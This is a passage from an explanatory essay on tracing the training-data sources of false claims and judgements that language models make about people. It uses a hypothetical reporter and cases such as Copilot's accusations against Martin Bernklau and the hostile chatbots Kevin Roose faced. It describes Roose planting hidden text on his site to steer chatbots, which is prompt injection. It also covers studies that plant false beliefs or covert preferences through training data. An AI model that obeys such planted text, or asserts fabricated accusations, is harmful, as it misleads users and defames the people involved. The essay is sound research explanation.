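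A model can produce a claim about a person in the same way, from what it has learned about that type of person. If it has learned from the media-bias essay to link small papers with unreliable reporters, and from other text that Voss works for a small paper, it can call her unreliable even if none of its training text discussed her reporting.

### Tracing 1,592 wrong answers

Correct guesses do little harm, so the causes of wrong answers matter more. Chang and colleagues traced the 1,592 wrong answers their model gave to test questions. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that supported the wrong answer. Only 7.1% of all the retrieved passages were supporting, or about 2.5 for each answer that had any.

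Many of the supported answers turned out to be right. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, which the test counted as wrong because its answer key listed "comedian". It also placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

The passage about the London park supports the model's sentence only if we ignore which park the question meant. An automatic judge could make the same mistake with a claim about a person. It could report that the page about the property dealer named Voss supports the claim about her conviction, without checking whether both refer to the same Voss.

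For the other 71.5% of wrong answers, TrackStar found no supporting passage in its top ten. Most of what it found matched the question or the answer only in part, which again suggests that the model was guessing. However, TrackStar may have missed supporting passages for some of these 1,138 answers, since it finds one for only about half of correct facts. A BM25 search for the wrong answers would have been a better check.

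### Why a model guesses instead of declining

A model can also answer that it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for what determines whether a model makes a claim or says it doesn't know. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

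The researchers tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" direction was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

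These directions affect the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, the smallest model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that direction from its weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

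Anthropic's model Claude seems to work similarly. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" signals can override this, sometimes wrongly.

This could be a particular problem for a court reporter like Voss, whose byline might appear on hundreds of articles that contain almost no information about her. A model might then recognise her name but have learned almost no facts about her. This is speculation, because Ferrando and colleagues defined known names by the facts the model got right. They didn't test names that appear often in the training data but with few facts about the person.

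The content of a false answer may come from pretraining, while the failure to decline may come from post-training, where developers can include examples of refusals. If the model generates an accusation against Voss because its training included too few such examples, a list of influential documents can't show this, since it can only include documents that are in the data.

### Joining facts from several documents

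TrackStar's clearest example of combining facts involves the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, who was born in Amsterdam. To infer from his birthplace that his native language was Dutch, a model must also have learned that people born in Amsterdam usually grow up speaking Dutch. It could have learned that from any of thousands of pages.

Joining can also produce a false accusation from true statements. Suppose one page lists Mara Voss as treasurer of a theatre in 2019, and another, which doesn't mention her, reports that the theatre's treasurer was convicted of fraud in 2021. The convicted treasurer was her successor, but a model that joins the two pages will attribute the conviction to Voss.

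*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested in a controlled experiment whether models can join information across training documents in this way. It gave five large cities, including Paris and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, 5,045 for each city. Every example gave only the distance or direction from a code-named city to a known one, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't simply pick a near neighbour.

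When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average without writing out any reasoning, although no training example contained the answer. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a food commonly eaten in the city, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even when the wrong answers were foods from neighbouring countries.

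The researchers conclude that the model probably worked out the cities during training, rather than by recalling a few examples when it answered. When they put up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the extra training, it essentially failed the task. If they are right, the identity of City 50337 is in the model's parameters even though no document in the training data states it.

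A second task shows why a list of ten training documents can be too short, in principle, to justify what a model has learned. The researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips and tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers calculated that doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. With ten flips, even the best possible rule is right only about 65% of the time. Yet the probabilities the models gave to the two answers correctly distinguished the coins for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

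The experiments used narrow, purpose-built datasets, whereas the facts about Voss would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. *Connecting the Dots* calls the ability unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old models. The code name also appeared in every example about a hidden city, which may have helped the model connect the evidence, and a person's name could do the same. In a harder task that gave the hidden information no name, models did poorly, though better than chance.

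### Blaming the reporter for the crime

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Copilot falsely stated that he had committed serious crimes. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explains that Bernklau had been a court reporter for years, and that Copilot attributed to him crimes whose trials he had covered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* also reports that he had covered these crimes as a journalist.

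It is well established that the statements were false and matched his subject matter. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because several separate accusations fit cases he had reported on.

How the model came to make the claim is less certain. Nieman Lab blames the statistical basis of language models for turning the court reporter's many bylines into a criminal record. This is plausible, because a model learns which words tend to follow a name, and words such as "convicted" and "sentenced" often follow a court reporter's name. Software that extracts the text of a web page can also lose the layout that separates the byline from the story. But this explanation comes from outside the company, and a match between the answer and the articles can't show how the articles led to the answer.

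It isn't clear that training was responsible. Copilot can search the web, so it may have fetched Bernklau's articles and misread them while answering. In that case, the underlying model's training data might not connect Bernklau to the crimes at all. Microsoft tried to remove the false statements, but they reportedly came back (AI Incident Database). Their return doesn't show whether training was responsible, since a model could repeat the error from its parameters or by misreading the same articles again.

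Researchers could test the two explanations separately. To test training, they could invent a reporter, add that byline to several hundred real court reports, train a model on them and ask it what the reporter is known for. If the model accuses the invented reporter of crimes, bylines alone are enough to cause the error. To test search, they could give a model the same articles in its prompt and then swap the bylines. If the accusation moves to the new name, the model is misreading the articles.

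The problem wouldn't be limited to reporters. Judges, lawyers, expert witnesses and victims also appear in text about crimes they didn't commit.

### Learning an accusation from a denial

The reply by Voss's editor, "It is untrue that Mara Voss is an unreliable journalist", contains the full accusation. A model trained on this sentence learns to predict each word from the words before it, so it is trained to continue "Mara Voss is" with "an unreliable journalist". In this sentence the continuation follows "It is untrue that", but the model may also learn to produce it without those words.

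Experiments with text labelled as false suggest that it can. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models treat false claims as true by training them on invented documents. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a false report that a golfer had turned down a move to a new tour, to absurd, such as a wrong law of gravity.

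In one variation, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, they also added a summary of which parts were false. Both variations made the model less likely to accept the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether such documents could be trusted, models easily identified them as false. It seems they either didn't apply this during training or learned the claim in spite of it.

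A false claim that a little-known person has a criminal conviction is plausible, so it is the kind of claim that the notices failed to stop. The standing of the cited sources also made no clear difference to whether the model treated a claim as true. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none.

However, the experiment doesn't closely resemble the editor's reply. Belief in a false claim typically appeared only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, each of which presented the claim as true for about 500 tokens. This is more like thousands of sites reposting a long news story that details an allegation, under a note that a court later dismissed it. A single sentence with the denial built into it may do no harm.

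*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that tested warnings on insecure code. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on different kinds of text, then asked it for code that could easily contain a security flaw.

| Training text | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
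| Descriptions of the flaws without any code | 33.3% |
| Passing references to security flaws | 23.3% |
| No extra training | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 answers each, too few for even a 20-point gap to be significant. More importantly, every answer from the model trained on warnings also included the warning. For Voss, the equivalent would be a chatbot that repeats her editor's denial, which is tactless but not false. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, the models asserted the false claims as true.

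The table may also be useful to people who write denials. The model learned much less from descriptions of a flaw without the code than from the code shown under a warning. By analogy, "Mara Voss's court reports are accurate" is probably safer for an editor to publish than a sentence that quotes the accusation, although an analogy with computer code is not reliable evidence.

Newer models may be better at understanding negation, at least when reading. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether several models could judge negated statements about geography before they had any post-training. OLMo 2 judged them poorly, although its internal state perfectly distinguished the true statements from the false ones. OLMo 3 made no mistakes. But understanding a negated claim may not stop a model from learning it as true, since Slocum and colleagues' models learned from false documents even though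 they could recognise them as false when asked.

A denial also creates a dilemma for anyone who acts on a trace. If an influence method ranks the editor's reply first, removing that reply from the training data would remove the only document that defends her.

### Do these claims have a source?

If no document states or implies that Voss was convicted, the claim has no support in the training data. No author accused her, and the accusation began with the model. The training data still influenced the claim, since a model trained on other text might never have produced it.

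Suppose the training data contains 400 court reports under Voss's name, and the model gives "was convicted of fraud" a probability of 30%. Suppose also that each report adds 0.01 to the log-odds of the claim and that these effects add up.

| Reports removed before retraining | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The ten most influential | 28% |
| All 400 | 0.8% |

The claim originates in the whole set of 400 bylined reports in the training data, so a list of the ten most influential documents would account for a fortieth of the effect. The list would also be close to arbitrary, because the reports are almost equally influential and small errors in the scores would decide which ten ranked highest. Someone who read those ten and found no accusation in them might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that the tool had failed.

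It is fair to count only influence that is specific to Voss. Otherwise everything could be called a source, including the pages that taught the model English, since it couldn't have accused her of anything without them. Removing Voss's 400 reports should lower the probability of the claim about her and leave the probability of the same claim about other reporters nearly unchanged, whereas removing a large part of the English text would make the model worse at all sentences, including "was convicted of fraud" after any other name.

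This test works less well for guesses. If the model's accusation against Voss comes from training text about people called Voss, or about reporters on small papers, the same text will affect what the model produces about others with that surname or job. The influence is real but isn't specific to her, so the source is best described as a pattern in the data.

### What a tracing tool should report

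For claims like these, as for a report that many pages repeat, a tool should describe groups of documents. It can't find the groups just by adding up influence scores over the whole training set, because the total error could be larger than the effect it is trying to measure. Suppose each of Voss's reports contributes 0.01, and each document's score is typically off by 0.0001. If the errors are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of documents. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining set, the total error would typically be about 6, while the combined effect of her 400 reports is 4.

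It is more practical to choose a likely group of documents first, for example by searching for her name, and then retrain without it. The experiment with an invented reporter takes less compute, but it shows only whether such documents can produce the error, not whether they did so in this model.

For the conviction claim, a useful report might read like this:

> In 31 of 100 attempts with web search turned off, the model claimed that Mara Voss had committed a crime. We found no document that supports this. Her name appears in 412 training documents, none of which states or implies that she committed a crime, and a search by meaning found one page about a different person named Voss. Of the 412 documents, 400 are court reports she wrote. When we retrained a smaller model without those reports, it stopped making the claim, though no single document had a measurable effect.

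The number of attempts matters because chatbots generate their words partly at random. A claim that appears once in 100 attempts may be mostly due to chance, so a trace of it would be weak evidence of where it came from.

The wording "we found no supporting document" is also deliberate, because a search can miss pages, and a developer may have searched the pretraining data but not the post-training data. The report should therefore list what the search covered. If the tool found documents that contain the claim's wording, such as the editor's reply, it should label each one as supporting the claim, denying it or concerning someone else. A hurried reader given only a list of links would assume that they all support the claim.

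## Can a judgement be traced as well as a fact?

Suppose the training data also contains a page that lists three corrections to Mara Voss's articles without comment. To test whether a method can trace the claim that she "is an unreliable journalist", researchers would first have to decide whether to label this page as supporting the claim.

A test of tracing can't be more precise than its labels, and careful readers often disagree about such labels. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 200 training documents as supporting, rejecting or neutral on eight policy issues. Their agreement ranged from 0.48 for financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

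### Many wordings and many documents

Unlike a question about a birthplace, a request for a judgement has no limited set of possible answers. A model's output can criticise Voss by calling her careless, by stating that some readers have questioned her accuracy, or by describing her career without mentioning her awards. Tracing one of these outputs may reveal little about the sources of the others.

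A judgement can also sum up many documents. Berdoz and colleagues argue that open-ended text has no practical ground truth for attribution, because a generated sentence may combine features of many training examples. They trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books, the latter to trace literary style. They then traced generated text and gave each model one extra training step on the highest-ranked passages. With Wikipedia, the top passage alone changed the probability of the output by 134%, and the top 20 together changed it by 77%. With the books, the top passage changed it by 98% and the top 20 by 471%. Influence on a judgement of a person may be spread across documents more as it is for style than as it is for a birthplace, though this is a guess.

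Post-training can also make judgements harder to trace. If developers have trained a model not to judge people, or to report criticism only as other people's opinion, the sentence "Mara Voss is an unreliable journalist" may be very improbable, even if the model learned a lot of criticism of her in pretraining. If a later version does produce the sentence, the most influential documents could be example conversations that trained it to answer bluntly and never mention her.

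Pretraining still seems to supply much of the content. Ceron and colleagues compared positions in the training data of three model families with positions in the models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.88 across the eight policy issues. Most of the models already showed this correlation before post-training. But the study covers policies rather than people, and because it compares samples of whole datasets with whole models, it can't identify which document led a model to a view. Other differences between the issues might also explain part of the correlation.

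### One sentence, a contrast or a direction

Researchers can calculate a training document's influence on any number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The obvious choice is the probability of the sentence the model produced. In the invented scores below, a positive number means that a document made the sentence more probable.

| Document | "is an unreliable journalist" | "is a reliable journalist" | Difference |
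|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral career profile | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Editor's denial | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Blog post | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| List of corrections | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The career profile ranks first when documents are scored on the unfavourable sentence alone, because it makes any statement about Voss as a journalist more probable. Subtracting the score for the favourable sentence moves it to the bottom. The denial then ranks first because it contains the exact words of the accusation. A different pair of sentences, such as "gets her facts wrong" and "gets her facts right", might put the blog post first.

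Averaging over a hundred such pairs would make the result depend less on wording and would take little extra computation, but someone still has to choose the pairs. The opposite of "unreliable" could be "reliable", "careful" or "acclaimed", and each choice measures something slightly different.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings by a single sentence with rankings by a contrast between two sentences. The rankings were fairly similar for facts and for two of the four grammar patterns tested. The single sentence wasn't enough for the other two patterns, including the choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", which differ by only one word. "Reliable" and "unreliable" also appear in much the same contexts, so judgements probably need the contrast too, but the team didn't test any evaluative claims.

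*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures influence on a direction in the model's internal state instead of on a sentence. To find a direction for disapproval, for example, researchers could average the internal state over disapproving texts and subtract the average over approving ones.

Let v be this direction and a(x) the model's internal state, at one chosen layer, on a text x, such as a question about Voss. The dot product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence takes the gradient of that number, g_v, and puts it where the ordinary formula has the query gradient. Apart from the sign, which is a matter of convention, the score of a training document z is:

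score(z) = g_v · H⁻¹g_z

The method uses the same Hessian H and document gradient g_z as an ordinary influence function, so it takes no less computation. On 1,000 examples it took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary method. Neither time includes inverting the Hessian.

### Faster versions that lose the question

Kowal and colleagues derive two faster versions. They leave out the Hessian, as TracIn does, and also the part of the formula that describes how a change in the parameters would affect the internal state on each text. What remains is the direction v and the change that a training example calls for in the internal state. The "projection difference" estimates this change by comparing the answer in the training example with the answer the model would have given:

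projection difference = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

The "vector filter" leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v · a(training answer).

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). A harsh training text has the internal state (2, 4), and the model's own answer to the same prompt has (2, 3.5). The vector filter gives the text a high score, 4.4, but the projection difference is only 0.4 because the model's own answer is almost as harsh. A milder text has the state (1, 3), and the model's own answer to its prompt has (1, 0.5), so the vector filter gives 3 and the projection difference is 2. The model has more to learn from the milder text, but the vector filter ranks it lower.

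The projection difference took 142 seconds to score the 1,000 examples, about 8 times faster than the full method, and the vector filter took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster. At the filter's speed, a thousand such machines could score all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data in two and a half days, if the documents were as short as the examples.

The faster versions have a serious drawback for a claim about Voss, because both remove g_v, the term through which the question about her enters the full formula. If they used a direction for disapproval, they would give high scores to harsh texts about anyone. Scoring only the pages that name her would avoid this, but would again miss the media-bias essay.

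### Filtering experiments

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods by removing training examples. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained objectionable opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice and mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model's answers worse on unrelated subjects. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and "sycophancy" (excessive flattery).

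The researchers then ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones and retrained the model. On all four datasets, Concept Influence lowered the trait scores more than ordinary influence functions did. The faster versions did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, but much worse when the connection was remote. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

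The choice of what to measure strongly affected the rankings. On most of the datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only about 0.4. In one example, the model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

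The team also filtered a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the "evil" score rose only to 0.8.

All these experiments are about traits of the model itself, not its opinion of a person. Researchers can find a direction for malice by comparing thousands of varied answers. But a model may not have a usable direction for disapproval of Mara Voss in particular, especially if her name is rare in the training data.

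### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) comes closer to judgements of named people and companies. It traces the influence of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that adds sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia. The group had made 125 edits on 115 pages, including pages about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians.

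In one test, the researchers paired 36 sections from the group's edits with 36 other sections from the same pages, such as company histories. They used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 for 80 queries about animal welfare. The group's sections made up 68% of the top five results, where chance would give 50%. For 90 other queries about the same companies and people, the share was 52%, which is consistent with chance.

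In another test, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 236 texts, half from the group's edits and half random Wikipedia passages, and calculated influence with MAGIC. They repeated this with five random seeds, which changed the order of the texts. For the animal-welfare queries, all ten of the most influential texts came from the group's edits in every run. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten did.

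Both tests show that text about animal welfare influences a model's predictions about animal welfare, but they don't show that the group's own wording or emphasis matters. Showing that would require a comparison with other people's writing on the same subject, as the researchers acknowledge. On average, 3.4 of the top five sections were the group's, where chance would give 2.5. That is a modest effect, given that half of the 72 candidates are about animal welfare and the other half aren't. The MAGIC result is more striking, but its control passages were random text on other topics.

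The study also doesn't check whether Llama's pretraining data contained the edits. TrackStar can score even text that the model never saw, and in the MAGIC test the researchers supplied the edits themselves. Yet they conclude that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. They compare pretraining sets of 15 trillion and 1 trillion tokens to estimate that the effect in those models is two to five times weaker than in their experiments. But they measured the effect by fine-tuning on 236 texts, half of them edits, so the comparison uses the wrong baseline.

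A further experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the edits and another on the control passages, and the first was 32% better at predicting animal-welfare text. The study's summary describes the test text as held out, but the description of the method suggests that the researchers tested the models on their training texts.

Brazilek and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells people, and they list this as a limitation. The sample queries are questions and search phrases such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", without answers, so the scores apparently don't measure whether a model would criticise the restaurant. One of the three authors belongs to the Wikipedia group, and all three disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations. The group has an interest in showing that its edits work, though that doesn't make the numbers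 wrong.

The edits that repeatedly ranked near the top contained specific commitments, dates and named critics. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's views didn't rank there consistently. If this holds for reporters, a dated account of a mistake could affect a model's answers about Voss more than a blogger's verdict would.

### Kevin Roose and the hostile chatbots

The best-known complaint about a chatbot's opinion of a person comes from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. In February 2023, Roose talked for two hours with Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, which called itself Sydney. The chatbot told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, Fortune (2023) reported. Roose says in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that his column about the conversation got "wall-to-wall news coverage", and Microsoft restricted the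 chatbot.

Over the following months, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots' hostile answers about him. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) quotes several. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis", which is an unproved opinion. When asked how it felt about Roose, Llama 3 produced several paragraphs of unsupported criticism that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

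Roose's explanation, in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), is that developers trained later models on the coverage of Sydney. Longreads quotes him as writing that the systems "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". Krueger and Osler call this likely and report that AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, agreed. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* calls it a theory, which is more accurate because none of these accounts describes a search of any model's training data.

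The screenshots are good evidence that chatbots gave these answers, but not of how often. Llama 3 had no connection to Microsoft's chatbot, but it came out more than a year after the Bing conversation, so its training data could have included the coverage. The answers could also have other causes. Llama 3 was asked for feelings, which invites a more dramatic answer than asking for a biography would. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer and blogger, suggests that many people online dislike Roose, in which case the models may have imitated them. Krueger and Osler write that, as far as they know, human commentators weren't making the same accusations. Searching the training data could help settle this disagreement, but neither side had access to it.

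Roose also added invisible text to his website, asking AI systems to describe him favourably. Within days, the chatbots' answers about him became more flattering. He couldn't rule out coincidence, but he had also hidden a false claim in the text, that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim and labelled it as a joke, so at least one chatbot had apparently read the page.

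Developers can't retrain and release their models in a few days, so any effect of the hidden text almost certainly came through web search. This result therefore doesn't support the theory about training data, and it raises the possibility that some of the earlier hostile answers also came from fetched pages.

Even if Roose is right about the training data, a trace probably wouldn't lead to a single article. The coverage was enormous, and a model could have combined it with fiction about machines that hold grudges.

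### How models rate public figures

A single screenshot is weak evidence of how a model usually answers, so researchers have measured models' judgements of many people. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. They first asked a model to describe the person, with no hint that they wanted an opinion. They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

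The ratings varied with the region where the developers worked. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favourable ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The models date from 2024, so current ones may rate these people differently.

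The ratings also varied with the language of the question, even for the same model. The model has the same parameters and training data in Arabic as in French, but different parts of that data may influence the answer. Tracing a criticism of Voss made in English might therefore not explain one made in Spanish.

Buyl and colleagues list several developer choices that could explain the differences between models, including the selection of training text, post-training and added safeguards, but their data can't separate these causes. The same problem affects *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Competing companies train on much of the same web text, so a model's bias in favour of its own maker suggests, but doesn't prove, that post-training or system instructions play a part.

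The two-step method would still be useful for tracing, because it gives a rating that doesn't depend on one wording. Researchers could retrain a model without the complaints about Voss, collect a hundred descriptions of her from both the original and retrained models, and compare the average ratings. However, the ratings come from finished text and don't change smoothly with the parameters, so an influence function can't use them directly.

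### Attitudes from text that never mentions the person

A model can even acquire an attitude to someone from training text that doesn't mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a model a preference for some animal, then ask it for unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. Another copy of the original model acquires the preference when trained on this text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that process images, including preferences for particular faces. The strength of the effect varied greatly between models and preferences.

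Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) made several models favour Ronald Reagan by training them on everyday questions and answers with detectable references to him removed.

A search for the person's name would find nothing in such data. An influence method might rank the right documents highly, but a reader would see only numbers or harmless answers in them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that even after a correct trace, the relation between the data and the behaviour would remain unclear.

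Examining such a dataset as a whole may be more informative. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for a written instruction matching what a model learns from a dataset. The method worked on data that seemed unrelated to the trait the researchers had selected it to produce. For an attitude to a person, it might return an instruction such as "Be critical of Mara Voss", which is easier to understand than a list of ten influential documents.

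None of this shows that a court reporter is likely to get a bad reputation this way. The researchers chose the attitudes deliberately and usually fine-tuned almost entirely on the text that carried them. Accidental transfer is more plausible for someone famous, since developers now train on trillions of tokens of machine-written text. It might have contributed to the answers about Roose, but there is no evidence that it did.

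### A test with known answers

No published test appears to include a judgement of a person for which the responsible training documents are known. The Reagan experiment comes closest, because Draganov and colleagues knew which dataset had created the preference. But they were testing defences against tampering, and didn't check whether attribution methods could pick out the responsible documents from a larger training set.

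It's hard to build such a test from real data. Sindlinger and colleagues' method requires a property that depends on particular examples and that a filter can remove, so they could use grammar and facts. No filter can find everything that makes a reporter look unreliable, and that impression may come from a combination of documents.

Using invented people would avoid much of this problem. Researchers could make up fifty reporters and write explicit verdicts on some of them, such as "never trust her". They would describe only incidents for others, such as a printed correction or a misreported sentence, and write neutral profiles of the rest. They would then mix these documents into ordinary training text, train several models with different random seeds, and rate the models' descriptions of each reporter.

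The researchers would then retrain the model separately without the verdicts, without the incidents, and without general text about bad journalism. If removing one of these groups reliably changed a reporter's rating, that group would be a correct answer for the tracing methods to find, and researchers could check whether BM25, TrackStar and Concept Influence found it. The reporters with only incidents would be the most informative cases, because no document about them would state the judgement the model had learned to make.

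## What can someone outside the company find out?

Most of the methods described so far need things that a person in Voss's position doesn't have. A text search needs the training text. Influence functions need the model's parameters as well, and MAGIC also needs the exact training setup and the order of the documents during training.

Very few developers release all of this. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared open models in *OLMo-Detect* and found that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had public data for every stage of training. Other companies, such as Meta with Llama, publish the parameters but not the training text. Developers of commercial chatbots usually publish neither, partly because the text could help competitors and people who want to sue them.

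| What a method needs | Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1 | Typical commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, for searching | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Parameters, for influence scores | Public | Public | Secret |
| Checkpoints and document order, for following the training run | Public | Secret | Secret |
| The probability of any chosen sentence | Available | Available | Rarely available |
| Answers to questions | Available | Available | Available |

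With Llama's parameters, Voss could calculate an influence score for a blog post she had found. But the formula gives a score for any text, so the result wouldn't show that Meta had trained on the post.

### Does the model link the claim to her name?

It makes sense to check whether the model connects the claim with Voss in particular before looking for a source. A model that readily continues "Voss was convicted of" with "fraud" may do the same for any name.

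*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) addresses this problem with WikiMem, a set of test sentences and a method for scoring them. WikiMem is built from 243 kinds of fact in the public database Wikidata, including "occupation" and "convicted of". For each fact, it compares the true value with 100 alternatives, in several phrasings.

The score uses the loss, L, which is lower for more probable text. It compares the person's name with a generic subject ("this person") and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe":

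score(value) = [L(generic) − L(name)] − α × average of [L(generic) − L(scrambled name)]

Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the generic subject cancel out. What remains is the average L for the scrambled names minus the L for the real one. In this invented example, a model completes "Mara Voss was convicted of":

| Crime | L, Mara Voss | Average L, scrambled names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
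| Fraud | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Arson | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

"Theft" is the most probable word, but it is just as probable after the scrambled names. "Fraud" has the highest score because her name doubles its probability, from about 15% to 30%.

Staufer tested 15 models on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. The test covered only occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a true value ranked first 38.8% of the time for well-known people and 22.4% of the time for lesser-known people. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate for lesser-known people was 6.9%, and a true value never ranked first for 46 of those 100 people.

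It's not entirely clear what these rates measure, because Staufer describes them in two ways, as the share of phrasings in which a true value came first and as a stricter count that requires success in every phrasing. A lenient count, which requires success in just one phrasing, gives over 80% for well-known people on the same Llama model. With eleven phrasings and 100 alternatives, though, a lenient success could happen by chance about one time in ten.

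Staufer didn't test "convicted of", and WikiMem looks for true values, but Voss has no convictions. She could use the chatbot's accusation in place of the true value and see whether it ranks above other crimes. A high ranking would mean the model links fraud to her name, but the link could still come from her own court reports.

### Testing a commercial chatbot

WikiMem needs the probability of sentences that the tester chooses, while commercial services give at most the probabilities of text the model wrote itself. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the test to this limit with a tool called LMP2. The tool gives the model a sentence whose last word is cut to two letters, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to complete the word. LMP2 repeats this with 20 random two-letter beginnings and up to five phrasings, then checks whether the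 answers settle on one value.

On eight models, the tool's confidence scores separated 100 famous people from 100 made-up names. In user studies with 303 EU residents, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 kinds of personal detail. It was right about sex or gender in 94% of cases and native language in 78%, but these can often be guessed from a name.

In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a correct answer as proof of memorisation. The model may have memorised the detail, inferred it from other clues or guessed a common answer, and the output looks the same in each case. A correct date of birth is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. A false accusation can't be checked this way, because a model could make the same one about many people.

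The tool can also give wrong answers with high confidence. For made-up people, most of the models gave stock answers, such as "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person writes with. In Voss's case, a model given the hint "fr" might produce "fraud" after almost any name.

A simpler test needs no special tool. Voss, or someone helping her, could turn web search off and ask the same open question 100 times about her and 100 times about each of several invented court reporters. If the accusation appears in 31 answers about her and in only one or two about each of the others, it is specific to her. If it appears about equally often for all of them, it is probably a guess based on the job. Mentioning fraud in the question would spoil the comparison.

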